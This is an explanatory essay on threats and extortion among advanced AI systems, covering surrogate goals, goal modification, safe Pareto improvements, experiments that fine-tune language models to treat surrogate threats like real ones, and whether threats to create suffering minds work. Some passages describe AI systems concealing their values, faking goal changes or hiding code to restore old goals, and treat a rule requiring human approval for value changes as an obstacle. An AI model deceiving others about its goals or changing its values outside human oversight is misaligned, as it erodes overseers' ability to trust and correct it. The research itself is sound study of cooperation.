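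They also point out that committing an agent never to give in has a drawback, because it harms the other side. Bob's refusal takes away Alice's chance of getting $1,000, so she has a reason to ignore it, disguise her threat as something else, or commit before he does. She would have less reason to resist a policy that left her chances of being paid unchanged and only made the threat harmless to Bob.

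## Could an AI system change its goals so that threats do little harm?

A refusal policy changes how an agent responds to threats but not what it wants. An AI system might also be able to change its own goals, or its designers might change them before deployment. They could try to make the system not worth extorting. More modestly, they could let extortion continue but ensure that an executed threat destroys nothing they care about. If that worked, it would remove most of the danger of astronomical suffering from threats.

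### Making a system a poor target

An agent's utility function scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. Agents normally have a reason to protect this function, since a system that wants paperclips would make fewer of them if it came to prefer thumbtacks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a system would usually change its utility function only under three conditions:

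- It expects the change to bring better results by its old standards.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

A system with no serious rivals would therefore have little reason to change. A system that feared blackmail might change its goals to include an enormous penalty for giving in, and let potential blackmailers see the change. In the earlier example, Bob loses $1,000 if he pays Alice and $10,000 if she presses her button. If he came to dislike paying extortionists as much as losing another $20,000, he would refuse even if he were certain she would press it.

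This in effect builds a refusal policy into the agent's goals. Bob is no longer tempted to relent, but a threatener that commits itself without looking at his goals can still ruin him. The penalty is also hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how a system would distinguish blackmail from a barista refusing to sell a latte for less than $3.95. A system with a penalty for meeting any such demand could not buy coffee, or pay off some of its enemies to make them allies.

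Threateners can also change their own goals to make their threats more believable. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents splitting $100, each of which has made any share below $80 unbearable to itself. Their demands add up to more than $100, so they get nothing. The ability to change one's goals can therefore cause conflicts as well as prevent them.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions another option, proposed by Stuart Armstrong. Designers could give a system's utility function a floor, so that the system counted everything below it as equally bad. They would set the floor lower than anything likely to happen unless someone deliberately made things worse. If the floor were at −1 million units and the world stood at zero, threatening 10¹⁵ units of harm would give a rival no more leverage than threatening a million.

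A floor helps most against far-fetched threats. Suppose a stranger threatens those 10¹⁵ units of harm, and the system puts the chance that the stranger can do it at one in 10¹². Without a floor, the expected loss is 1,000 units, so the system should give up anything worth less than that to prevent the harm. With the floor, the expected loss is a millionth of a unit. Philosophers call this kind of extortion "Pascal's mugging".

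However, a credible threat of a million units would still work. The floor would also create a serious flaw in a system meant to prevent suffering, because it changes only what the system cares about. If a rival ignored the floor and began creating 10¹⁵ units of suffering, the designers would care as much as ever, but the system would have no reason to stop the rival after the first million.

### Deflecting threats to a platinum sphere

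In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), proposed a way to make executed threats harmless. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann published the first account in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goal". A surrogate goal is a goal that is harmless to violate, added to an agent to draw threats away from what its designers care about.

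Baumann's example is an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so that others can extort it with death threats. The scheme works like this:

1. The agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm.
2. It convinces potential threateners that it has really changed.
3. Someone who would have threatened to kill it now threatens to make the sphere.
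4. The agent decides whether to pay just as it would have if its life had been at stake.
5. If it refuses and the threatener follows through, the only result is a platinum sphere.

A system that cares about suffering could adopt the goal of preventing platinum spheres from being made. Rivals would then threaten to make spheres, and if negotiations failed, they would waste some platinum instead of creating suffering minds.

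In the example of Alice's button, suppose Bob leaves his decisions to an AI agent that he has built to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money exactly as it would treat her pressing the button. Alice can now make either threat at the same cost.

| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob, if she used the button | Bob, if she used the surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's agent pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
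| Bob's agent refuses and Alice follows through | $9,500 | $0 | $10,000 |

If the agent refuses 40% of the time, Bob averages $5,400 when Alice threatens to press the button and $9,400 when she threatens to burn money. Alice averages $10,400 either way, so she has no reason to object.

Bob is still worse off than if nobody had threatened him. A surrogate goal doesn't stop the target from losing resources or a malicious agent from growing more powerful through extortion. Baumann acknowledges both limits and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

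### What a surrogate goal needs

The new goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals. If it concerns platinum spheres of one exact size, the agent can ignore them until someone makes a threat, because such spheres almost never occur by chance. Baumann considers it more elegant for the goal to become active only when someone makes a threat, but the agent would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade.

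The surrogate should also be unrelated to the original goal. If an agent that feared death chose "prevent murder" as its surrogate, a single death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals were unrelated, a threatener could apply more pressure by threatening both. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, such as disliking spheres more the larger they are. A threatener could then apply more pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere, instead of also threatening the original goal.

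If the threatener thinks the new goal is a trick, it will threaten the original goal, and the agent will be no better off. Once an agent really hates platinum spheres, it has a reason to hide this, because revealing it would invite threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Designers could also build the goal in from the start, and rivals might be able to verify it by running accurate simulations of the system.

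Finally, the change should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them less profitable, threateners might punish agents for adopting surrogate goals by attacking their original goals. If it made them more profitable, there would be more extortion. Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. For example, better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheaper to produce, or industrial demand might make platinum scarce. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose vulnerability to threats rises and falls with that of the original goal.

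Having many agents complicates this further. If someone's relatives also want that person to live, a death threat pressures the whole family. If each relative has chosen a different surrogate, a threat against one surrogate pressures only the relative who chose it, so the threatener may prefer to threaten the person's life. AI systems that all care about suffering would have the same problem unless they coordinated their choice of surrogates.

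A more ambitious version would make threats beneficial when carried out. Miller and colleagues describe a system that wants paperclips and comes to hate green ones. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal. Similarly, a system that wanted to reduce suffering could come to hate some outcome that its designers would welcome. Baumann considers this version especially fragile because the system might oppose that outcome even when nobody had threatened it.

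### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which leave no principal (the person or group an agent acts for) worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a commission of experts decide what to do. By default, each commission will raise an army, because a country without one could be invaded, and will then either demand the desert or yield it.

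The countries could instead agree to raise no armies and send only their leaders to claim the desert. They would also instruct their commissions to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

| Decision | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions value it | Without armies, in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
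| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. The only difference is that a clash no longer causes a war. Neither country needs to estimate how likely a clash is, or agree with the other about who should get the desert. In one equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the two clash one time in sixteen. In that case, the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

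The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another, whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's. Otherwise, one country could secretly raise an army and invade.

Safe Pareto improvements don't exist for every conflict, but researchers have found ways to make them available more often. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or sell a bet on the outcome to an outsider. The paper tests the first two additions on 50,000 random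 games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Both made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common, and payments helped more.

The bet works even in some games where the other methods fail. In one version of Chicken, each player either swerves or dares. They get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if both dare and collide. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players agree to swerve in reality but to play the game on paper first. If both dare on paper, each pays 12 units to an outsider, which leaves them with −9 each, as in a real collision. The outsider pays them in advance for this chance of winning 24 units. If each player dares one time in six, the bet is worth two thirds of a unit, which the players share.

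The players are still afraid to dare because they could really lose 12 units, but a clash now moves resources to someone else instead of destroying them. Two AI systems that controlled nearly everything might have trouble finding an outsider to take the bet. A game can also have several safe Pareto improvements that favour different players, so the players may have to bargain over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tended to make this bargaining harder, since payments give the players another way to compete for the gains.

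### Experiments with language models

The language-model study by Oesterheld and colleagues is the first experimental test of surrogate goals. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner named David buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

The researchers tried four methods of making models respond to both versions alike:

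- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Three steps.** The model first checked whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the message as the corresponding real threat. A fresh copy of the conversation then answered the rewritten message, without any mention of surrogate goals.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** They trained a model specifically to do the rewriting.
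- **Fine-tuning.** They trained a model on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as if they were real ones.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in. They also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat. A model that had adopted the goal too broadly might, for example, campaign against an art installation that burned banknotes.

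| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Average change in behaviour without a threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other two | A little over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Prompting without written reasoning changed behaviour by more than 10 points in situations without a threat, a change the researchers considered unacceptable for most uses. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to real threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With prompting, Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall.

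The researchers favoured the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better when GPT-3.5 was trained on its own answers than on those of the more capable GPT-4.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which made the task trivial. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to write detailed instructions to get more sensible behaviour before they could test surrogate goals. A system that bargained over high stakes would need a sensible way of responding to real threats before it used a surrogate goal.

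The results show that designers can get a model to treat a harmless threat much like a harmful one, at least when the model can only give in or refuse. They don't show that a threatener would choose the harmless threat, because the experiments had no real threatener. The study also leaves open what should happen when more responses are possible. For example, if a company could answer negative advertisements with positive ones, it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

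### Would a threatener choose the surrogate?

Alice may know something about her costs that Bob doesn't. Suppose he thinks either threat would cost her $500, but burning money would also embarrass her in front of her business partners, which she counts as another $100. She will then threaten to press the button, because that costs her less. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making the surrogate cheaper to threaten, so that threatening it remains the better choice even if she has hidden costs like this. But cheaper threats strengthen the threatener's bargaining position.

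*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off. Suppose the threatener's losses from the two threats vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one unit, and only the threatener knows them. The target can choose how much smaller the loss from the surrogate threat is on average. The table gives results from the paper's formulas for a fully credible threat.

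| Average discount on the surrogate | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Target's average bargaining loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 units |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 units |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 units |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 units |

If an executed threat would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, a discount of 2 units prevents about 92 units of expected harm, while the target loses about 1 unit. If the harm were only 10 units, the target would lose slightly more from the same discount than it prevented. This favours surrogate goals when the threatened suffering is enormous. But with this discount, 8% of threats would still target the original goal, which could be a lot if each threatened astronomical suffering.

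The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) gives an example in which the threatener would do very badly if the target turned out to be almost immune, and would gain little from extra vulnerability. Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate is typically off by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. The surrogate must then seem about 1.6 times as vulnerable as the original goal to attract the threat. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of 7.4, the surrogate must seem 7.4 times as vulnerable, which could greatly weaken the target's bargaining position.

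An agent may find it hard to prove that its new goal is real without letting that goal interfere with its other goals. People can see that an agent wants to survive because it keeps avoiding danger. An agent that never acts against platinum spheres gives no such evidence, and campaigning against them would waste resources. Baumann suggests making AI systems' goals transparent instead. With the three-step method, the threatener would need to verify that the target used the program that rewrites threats and would keep using it after a refusal.

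### Would the new goal last?

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and argued that it fails because the modified goal is not stable when the agent reflects on it. Once an agent hates platinum spheres, threats to make them are no longer harmless to it. It then has a reason to protect itself with another surrogate, or to remove its hatred of spheres so that nobody can exploit that hatred. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to care about keeping its modified goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to implement this. A ban on all further changes to its goals might prevent useful ones.

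He expects no such problem for updateless agents. Such an agent responds to threats about spheres as if it hated spheres, without needing to hate them, because that policy serves its original goal. CLR similarly notes that a target only has to respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way, without any broad change in its goals.

Miller and colleagues describe how a series of goal changes can go wrong. A system that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. A stronger system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip. The first system now opposes paperclips, though each change seemed worthwhile when it made it. It could have avoided this by accepting only changes that were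 also improvements by the standards of all its earlier goals.

Others may also worry that an AI system has only pretended to change its goals, or has hidden a program that will restore the old ones later. These doubts make goal changes less useful, but they are weaker if designers build in the surrogate goal from the beginning and rivals can inspect the result.

### Would both sides take part?

Agents may take more risks once they feel protected, as with other safeguards against conflict. Vojtěch Kovařík has formalised this objection. He argues that safe Pareto improvements work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though the scheme did not exist.

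Suppose Bob realises that a refusal can no longer ruin him, and trains his agent to refuse surrogate threats 80% of the time instead of 40%. Alice now loses an average of $200 per surrogate threat. If the agent still refuses only 40% of threats against his savings, she earns an average of $400 by threatening to press the button. So she goes back to the button, and Bob loses his protection. Companies that keep copying whichever agents lose the least money may also end up with agents that refuse more often, without planning to or understanding why.

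Oesterheld accepts that it would be a problem if he made decisions differently for years because he expected to use surrogate goals later. He proposes adopting the surrogate goal first and deciding on other commitments afterwards. An agent that already hates burning money has as much to lose from a surrogate threat as from a real one, so it has no reason to become reckless. Two companies could get a similar effect by sending lawyers to negotiate and paying them less if a surrogate threat was carried out. The companies might still hire more aggressive lawyers, but this would be less of a concern if they used their existing ones.

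In its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, CLR distinguishes two tests for this problem. An agent passes the first if its demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part in the scheme. It passes the second if its demands are the same as if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% of a resource, but would have demanded 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part, passes only the first test. Researchers have not settled which test rivals would insist on.

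DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, directly address the incentive to take part. They study programs that make their usual demands but, if those demands clash, propose a less destructive outcome and accept it if the other program proposes the same one. For example, two AI systems might disagree about what values to give a successor, and one might threaten to set off a doomsday device. Their programs could agree that each would instead try to take control without the device.

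Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. In the earlier game of Chicken, two agents that both insisted would get at least 10 units each instead of nothing. The guarantee would be much more valuable to a system facing a threat of astronomical suffering, since a failed negotiation would be no worse than giving in.

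CLR wants to relax or better understand several of these assumptions:

- The agents choose their programs independently, although in reality one might commit first to influence the other.
- Agents don't expect those that reject the scheme to bargain harder against those that accept it. A rival might do so if it based its demands on crude information, such as whether its opponent used these programs at all.
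- Each agent can verify how the other's program would have behaved in situations that never arose.

CLR also reports a flaw in one of the paper's algorithms, which offers a fallback without conditions and so gives others a reason to demand more. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but CLR has yet to confirm that formally. If these assumptions fail, an AI could still turn down a safer procedure because it expects its opponent to yield, as Clippy does in DiGiovanni's earlier example.

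### Would capable systems do this without being prepared?

People already have customs that resemble safe Pareto improvements. CLR mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy. These customs suggest that agents can sometimes find less destructive ways to settle a conflict without a theory of how those methods work. AI systems that could make binding commitments and inspect each other's goals should find such methods more easily.

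A target of threats has a strong incentive to adopt a surrogate goal, because it could lose far less when negotiations fail. A threatener that only wants the target's resources has little reason not to threaten the surrogate goal instead, especially if doing so takes slightly fewer resources. A surrogate goal gives much less protection against a rival that hates the target or wants suffering for its own sake, because that rival would prefer to threaten what the target originally valued.

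CLR expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It mainly worries that early systems, or the people overseeing them, could rule out such improvements by mistake. They might make a hasty commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation, or make their own demands in a way that gives rivals a reason not to take part in one. A sensible safety rule could also prevent a safe Pareto improvement. If developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval, and a war kills everyone who could approve a change, the system can never adopt a surrogate goal.

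Some evidence suggests that AI systems may not work this out early. CLR's researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. Systems capable of making dangerous commitments might therefore appear before systems that understand the alternatives. CLR plans to test models for mistakes in this reasoning, and to persuade AI companies to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where doing so takes little effort.

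A superintelligent system that could still adopt a surrogate goal would probably do so with little prompting. Designers matter more before a system becomes superintelligent, when it may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments. Without solving every problem in the theory, they could avoid rules that permanently prevent harmless changes of this kind, and give systems good material on the subject before letting them make irreversible commitments.

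## Is creating suffering an effective way to threaten a rival?

Sceptics argue that threatening to create suffering is a poor way to influence a rival. If so, surrogate goals would matter less. The threat works only if the target cares about suffering, and carrying it out takes computing power that the threatener could use for its own goals. Creating suffering may also provoke other agents who would have ignored an ordinary dispute. The threatener could instead threaten to destroy the rival's hardware, or it could just take what it wants.

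In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". Apart from revenge and sport, its only use is to change somebody's behaviour. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but a threat to hurt needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. A driver who pushes into an intersection counts on other drivers to avoid a crash, so the tactic fails against an unmanned vehicle. A threat to torture simulated people would likewise fail against a system that cares only about paperclips, because their suffering doesn't matter to it.

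Most human targets might not care much either. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a forum post in favour of discussing s-risks openly, imagines someone telling the US president that 10⁵⁰ simulated beings will be tortured unless he obeys. The president would go back to work, and one identifiable American victim would worry him more. Even a philosopher who cared about simulated minds would have a career, a body and loved ones that someone could threaten more easily. This is convincing about people, but a superintelligent target may have no body or loved ones. It would still have hardware and territory, so creating suffering should be compared with destroying those assets.

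### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three ratios for judging whether extortion is likely to work. Let a be an agent's payoff if the target gives in, b its payoff if nothing happens, and c its payoff if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Subscript 1 refers to the threatener and subscript 2 to the target.

| Ratio | Formula | Alice's button |
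| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatener's possible gain over its possible loss | r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) | 1,000 / 500 = 2 |
| Target's cost of paying over its further loss from refusal | r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) | 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11 |
| Threat ratio | t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) | 10,000 / 500 = 20 |

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if three conditions all hold: r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would rise to 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay. During the Cold War, neither superpower could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear attack. The harm would have been enormous compared with the payment, but the threatener stood to lose far too much from retaliation.

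These limits are rules of thumb. In the button example, Alice's break-even chance of refusal, two-thirds, equals r₁ / (1 + r₁), and Bob's break-even chance of follow-through, 10%, equals r₂ / (1 + r₂). Setting both limits at 1 therefore tests whether the threat would make sense if refusal and follow-through each had a 50% chance. A threat with an r₁ of 0.5 can still make sense for the threatener if fewer than a third of targets refuse.

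The threat ratio compares one agent's harm with another's loss, so both must be measured in a common unit. Dollars would work, but utility functions have arbitrary scales. For suffering, a reasonable unit is the amount of resources the target would give up to prevent it. The ratio also adds little when a payment is worth the same to both sides, because t then equals r₁ × (1 + 1/r₂), and any threat that passes the first two tests also passes the third. The ratio is more useful for comparing weapons.

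### Destroying assets or creating suffering

Suppose A wants 10 units of computing power from B and can use 5 units to carry out a threat, either by destroying 50 of B's units or by running suffering minds. B might be indifferent to the suffering, or might consider it as bad as losing 500 units. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Threat | Harm to B, in units | r₁ | r₂ | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
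| Destroy assets, either target | 50 | 2 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Create suffering, indifferent target | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Create suffering, target that strongly disvalues it | 500 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |

The indifferent target would lose 10 units by giving in and nothing by refusing, so r₂ has no useful meaning and the threat has no chance of working. A threat against assets works on both targets, so it is the safer choice for an agent that doesn't know what its rival values.

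Destroying assets has other advantages. If the damage also weakened a competitor, and A valued that at 3 units, A's net loss from following through would fall from 5 units to 2 and r₁ would rise to 5. Creating suffering brings A no such benefit. Destruction also often takes little effort. Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) quotes Schelling's preface, in which a delinquent with matches burns down in an hour a house that took years to build. And if A lost 5 units in capturing 20 of B's, it would gain 15 overall without needing B's agreement.

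But B can defend its assets. If its defences stopped 90% of A's attack, the harm would fall from 50 units to 5, and B would rather accept that than give up 10. Those defences wouldn't stop A from creating suffering on A's own hardware, so B would have to attack A or persuade it to stop. Schelling similarly noted that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but one side's pain or grief does not reduce the other's.

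Threats can also get things that force can't. Schelling's example is a policeman who gets a prisoner to walk to jail himself by using a hold that will hurt if the prisoner stops. A might want B to hand over knowledge, change a policy or help with a project, none of which A could easily get by force. A threat against B's hardware might achieve this, but it would risk destroying what A wanted to use.

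B also has to believe that giving in will prevent the harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that ransomware works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data. Even after a competitor gives in, an agent that threatened to destroy its hardware may still be tempted to do so, whereas an agent that threatened to cause suffering has no such temptation if it gains nothing from the suffering, although it might make another demand.

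### Cheap threats against a target that cares

The proponents' main reply is in the last row of the table. A target that strongly disvalues suffering should refuse only if it thinks there is less than a 2% chance that A will follow through, compared with 20% for the threat against its assets. A could also make a much smaller threat. If suffering and harm to B grow in proportion to the computing power used, A could match the 50 units of harm from the attack on B's assets while giving up only half a unit itself. That would raise r₁ to 20, and threatening would be worthwhile unless more than 95% of such targets refused.

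Threatening to create suffering may be useless against most rivals but very effective against the few that care most about preventing it. The sceptic observes that most agents wouldn't respond, which limits the number of such threats. But this is less reassuring if one powerful system has taken on humane values.

People already exploit each other's consciences. Schelling called hostages the power to hurt in its purest form, and recounted that Genghis Khan forced captive women, children and old men to march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. *Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) describes a villain who will kill fifty hostages unless you kill one innocent person she hates. Her threat would not work on someone who doesn't care about the fifty.

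The tactic can also serve better causes. *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* discusses protesters who stop an operation by placing themselves where continuing it could injure or kill them. It says this looks like moral blackmail, because the protesters seem to exploit their targets' tendency to act morally, but argues that it can be justified. The protest works only if the people carrying out the operation would rather stop than hurt someone.

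Current language models provide only weak evidence about whether AI targets would respond to such threats. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) had nine models choose between scoring points and either avoiding a described pain or gaining a described pleasure. Four of them gave up points once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for pain but not for pleasure. *The Pain Axis* (2026) examined 25 open-weight models and found a direction in their internal activity that tracks statements about pain, including grief and humiliation. A threat to create suffering would require a target willing to give up resources to spare other minds, and neither finding shows that a system would do this.

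A vulnerable target could try to hide what it cares about, so that a threatener couldn't find the most effective threat. That would be hard for a system that openly spent resources on preventing suffering. Baumann also suggests accumulating things that a threatener can't use. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice couldn't extort anything from him, even with a button that would erase the PhD and everything he had learned. An AI system could invest in knowledge for the same reason, but it would probably still need computing power, which almost any rival would want.

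### Would other agents retaliate?

A threat to create suffering harms everyone who cares about suffering, so the target may have allies. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann argues that what matters is how far an agent's values overlap with those of powerful agents. Sympathisers without power would not deter the threatener, even if there were millions of them.

Suppose five powerful systems besides B would each impose a loss of 3 units on A if it carried out the threat. A's total loss from following through would then rise from 5 units to 20, and r₁ would fall from 2 to 0.5. If the five respond just as strongly to small threats that A would lose little by carrying out, retaliation discourages those threats even more. For the threat with a loss of half a unit, A's loss would rise to 15.5 units, and r₁ would fall from 20 to about 0.65.

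However, the target's two other ratios would remain very favourable to A. If B were almost certain to give in, A might accept the risk. A threatener would also look for values that its target holds strongly and others don't share. Baumann points out in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* that most people who are kind to dogs do little for farm animals. Powerful systems might similarly care about human suffering but not about that of strange digital minds. A could then threaten to create such minds, and B might face the threat alone.

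A threatener may care a little about suffering. If A cared about it 4% as much as B did, the suffering in the large threat would be as bad for A as losing 20 units, and r₁ would fall from 2 to 0.4. The same concern would discourage a small threat less. If A used half a unit of computing power, it would lose the equivalent of 2.5 units in all, and r₁ would still be 4. Slight concern among threateners might therefore reduce the size of their threats more than the number.

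Spreading concern for suffering could therefore create allies for a target and make threateners more reluctant, but it could also create new targets. Baumann considers the overlap in values a weak argument for spreading one's own values, and he isn't sure that it outweighs the danger of attracting threats against those values. Mild concern among all powerful agents would probably be safer than intense concern in just one.

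### Does pain cost less to produce than pleasure?

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman compared two kinds of hypothetical hardware, one designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy and the other as much pain as possible. His default guess, based on symmetry, was that the two would produce equal amounts.

This matters for threats because many possible targets would value happiness as well as oppose suffering. Suppose B uses its computing power to run happy minds, gives pleasure and pain equal weight, and Shulman is right. If A devotes 5 units to pain, B is as badly off as if it had lost 5 units of its own, so the threat ratio is 1. B wouldn't give up 10 units to prevent this, and A would have to put more than 10 units at risk to gain 10. Weapons that destroyed ten units for every unit used would make a far better threat.

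The high ratio in the table therefore depends on some asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If B gave pain ten times the weight of pleasure, and creating a given amount of pain took a tenth of the computing power needed for the same amount of pleasure, the threat ratio would be 10 × 10 = 100. With only one of these asymmetries, the ratio would be 10, the same as for destroying assets.

Knutsson (2017) objects that Shulman's question may have no clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that someone can notice, but a machine that produced huge numbers of these might not seem to suffer very much. Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison excludes the cost of developing the hardware. Pain might be easier to engineer than pleasure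 even if the hardware for each ran equally efficiently.

Torturing people is easier at present than making them blissful. One explanation is that animals look for shortcuts to pleasure but not to pain, so evolution only had to block the shortcuts to pleasure. Engineers with complete control over a mind's design might be able to remove that difference. Magnus Vinding, in a 2022 reply to Shulman published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, questions whether any happiness could be as intense as the worst suffering. On some Epicurean views it could not, because pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent.

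A target that cares only about suffering values computing power by how much suffering it can prevent. If B could prevent as much suffering with a quarter of a unit as A could create with 5, B should keep its 10 units and use them where they would help most. But B would be easier to extort if it had already prevented all the suffering it could reach, because it would then have no better use for its resources than meeting A's demands and might give up nearly everything.

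### Does caring about suffering attract threats?

An agent that hates suffering might do more harm than good by existing if its hatred gives others a reason to create suffering. *Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay from Forethought, gives a small-scale example. Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat lots of them. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. But Alice has a reason to threaten the animals only because Bob exists and cares about them, so his existence puts them at risk.

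However, agents that hate suffering can prevent a lot of it. Forethought argues that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who did care could pay the rest to treat them better, provided that this was cheap. Baumann notes that basic welfare laws and stunning before slaughter prevent much of the suffering that factory farms would otherwise cause, even though most people care fairly little about farm animals. Both examples involve incidental suffering, which would occur whether or not anyone made threats.

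Whether an agent that tries to prevent suffering reduces it overall depends on how often rivals carry out threats against it and how much suffering those threats cause. Suppose the agent would prevent 100 units of incidental suffering, and an executed threat would create 5,000. The agent reduces suffering overall if the chance of an executed threat is below 2%. If it also lost half its resources to extortion, and so prevented only 50 units, the chance would have to be below 1%. Forethought also worries about this loss of influence, because agents with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves.

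An agent's ability to handle threats may therefore matter more than how strongly it hates suffering. A capable system that resisted extortion, or had adopted a surrogate goal, could use its influence without giving rivals much reason to create suffering. An inexperienced one might attract threats before it had enough power to prevent much suffering elsewhere. Some people conclude that a civilisation should understand these questions better before committing to a strong stance on suffering. But waiting is also harmful if nobody in the meantime bargains for the minds that suffer as a by-product of other agents' plans.

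## Could a threat to create suffering minds be checked, or would it be a bluff?

A system can see the damage if a rival destroys its hardware, but it can't see suffering inside a computer that the rival controls. Before giving in to a threat to create suffering minds, the system has to judge whether the rival could create them, whether it would do so after a refusal, whether it would run the real program or an imitation that takes less computing power, and whether the program would feel anything.

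Even multiplied together, these doubts may not be enough to justify refusing. In the earlier example, B would lose 10 units by giving in and considers the threatened suffering as bad as losing 500, so it should give in if it thinks the chance of that suffering is more than 2%. Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that A has the ability, a 30% chance that A would then act on a refusal, a 50% chance that A would use the real program, and a 50% chance that the program would suffer. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of the threatened suffering. B should therefore give in even though it thinks the threat is probably empty, unless it has a policy of refusing. Against the smaller threat, which B considers only as bad as losing 50 units, the threshold is 20%, so the same doubts would justify refusing.

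### An AI threatens its guard

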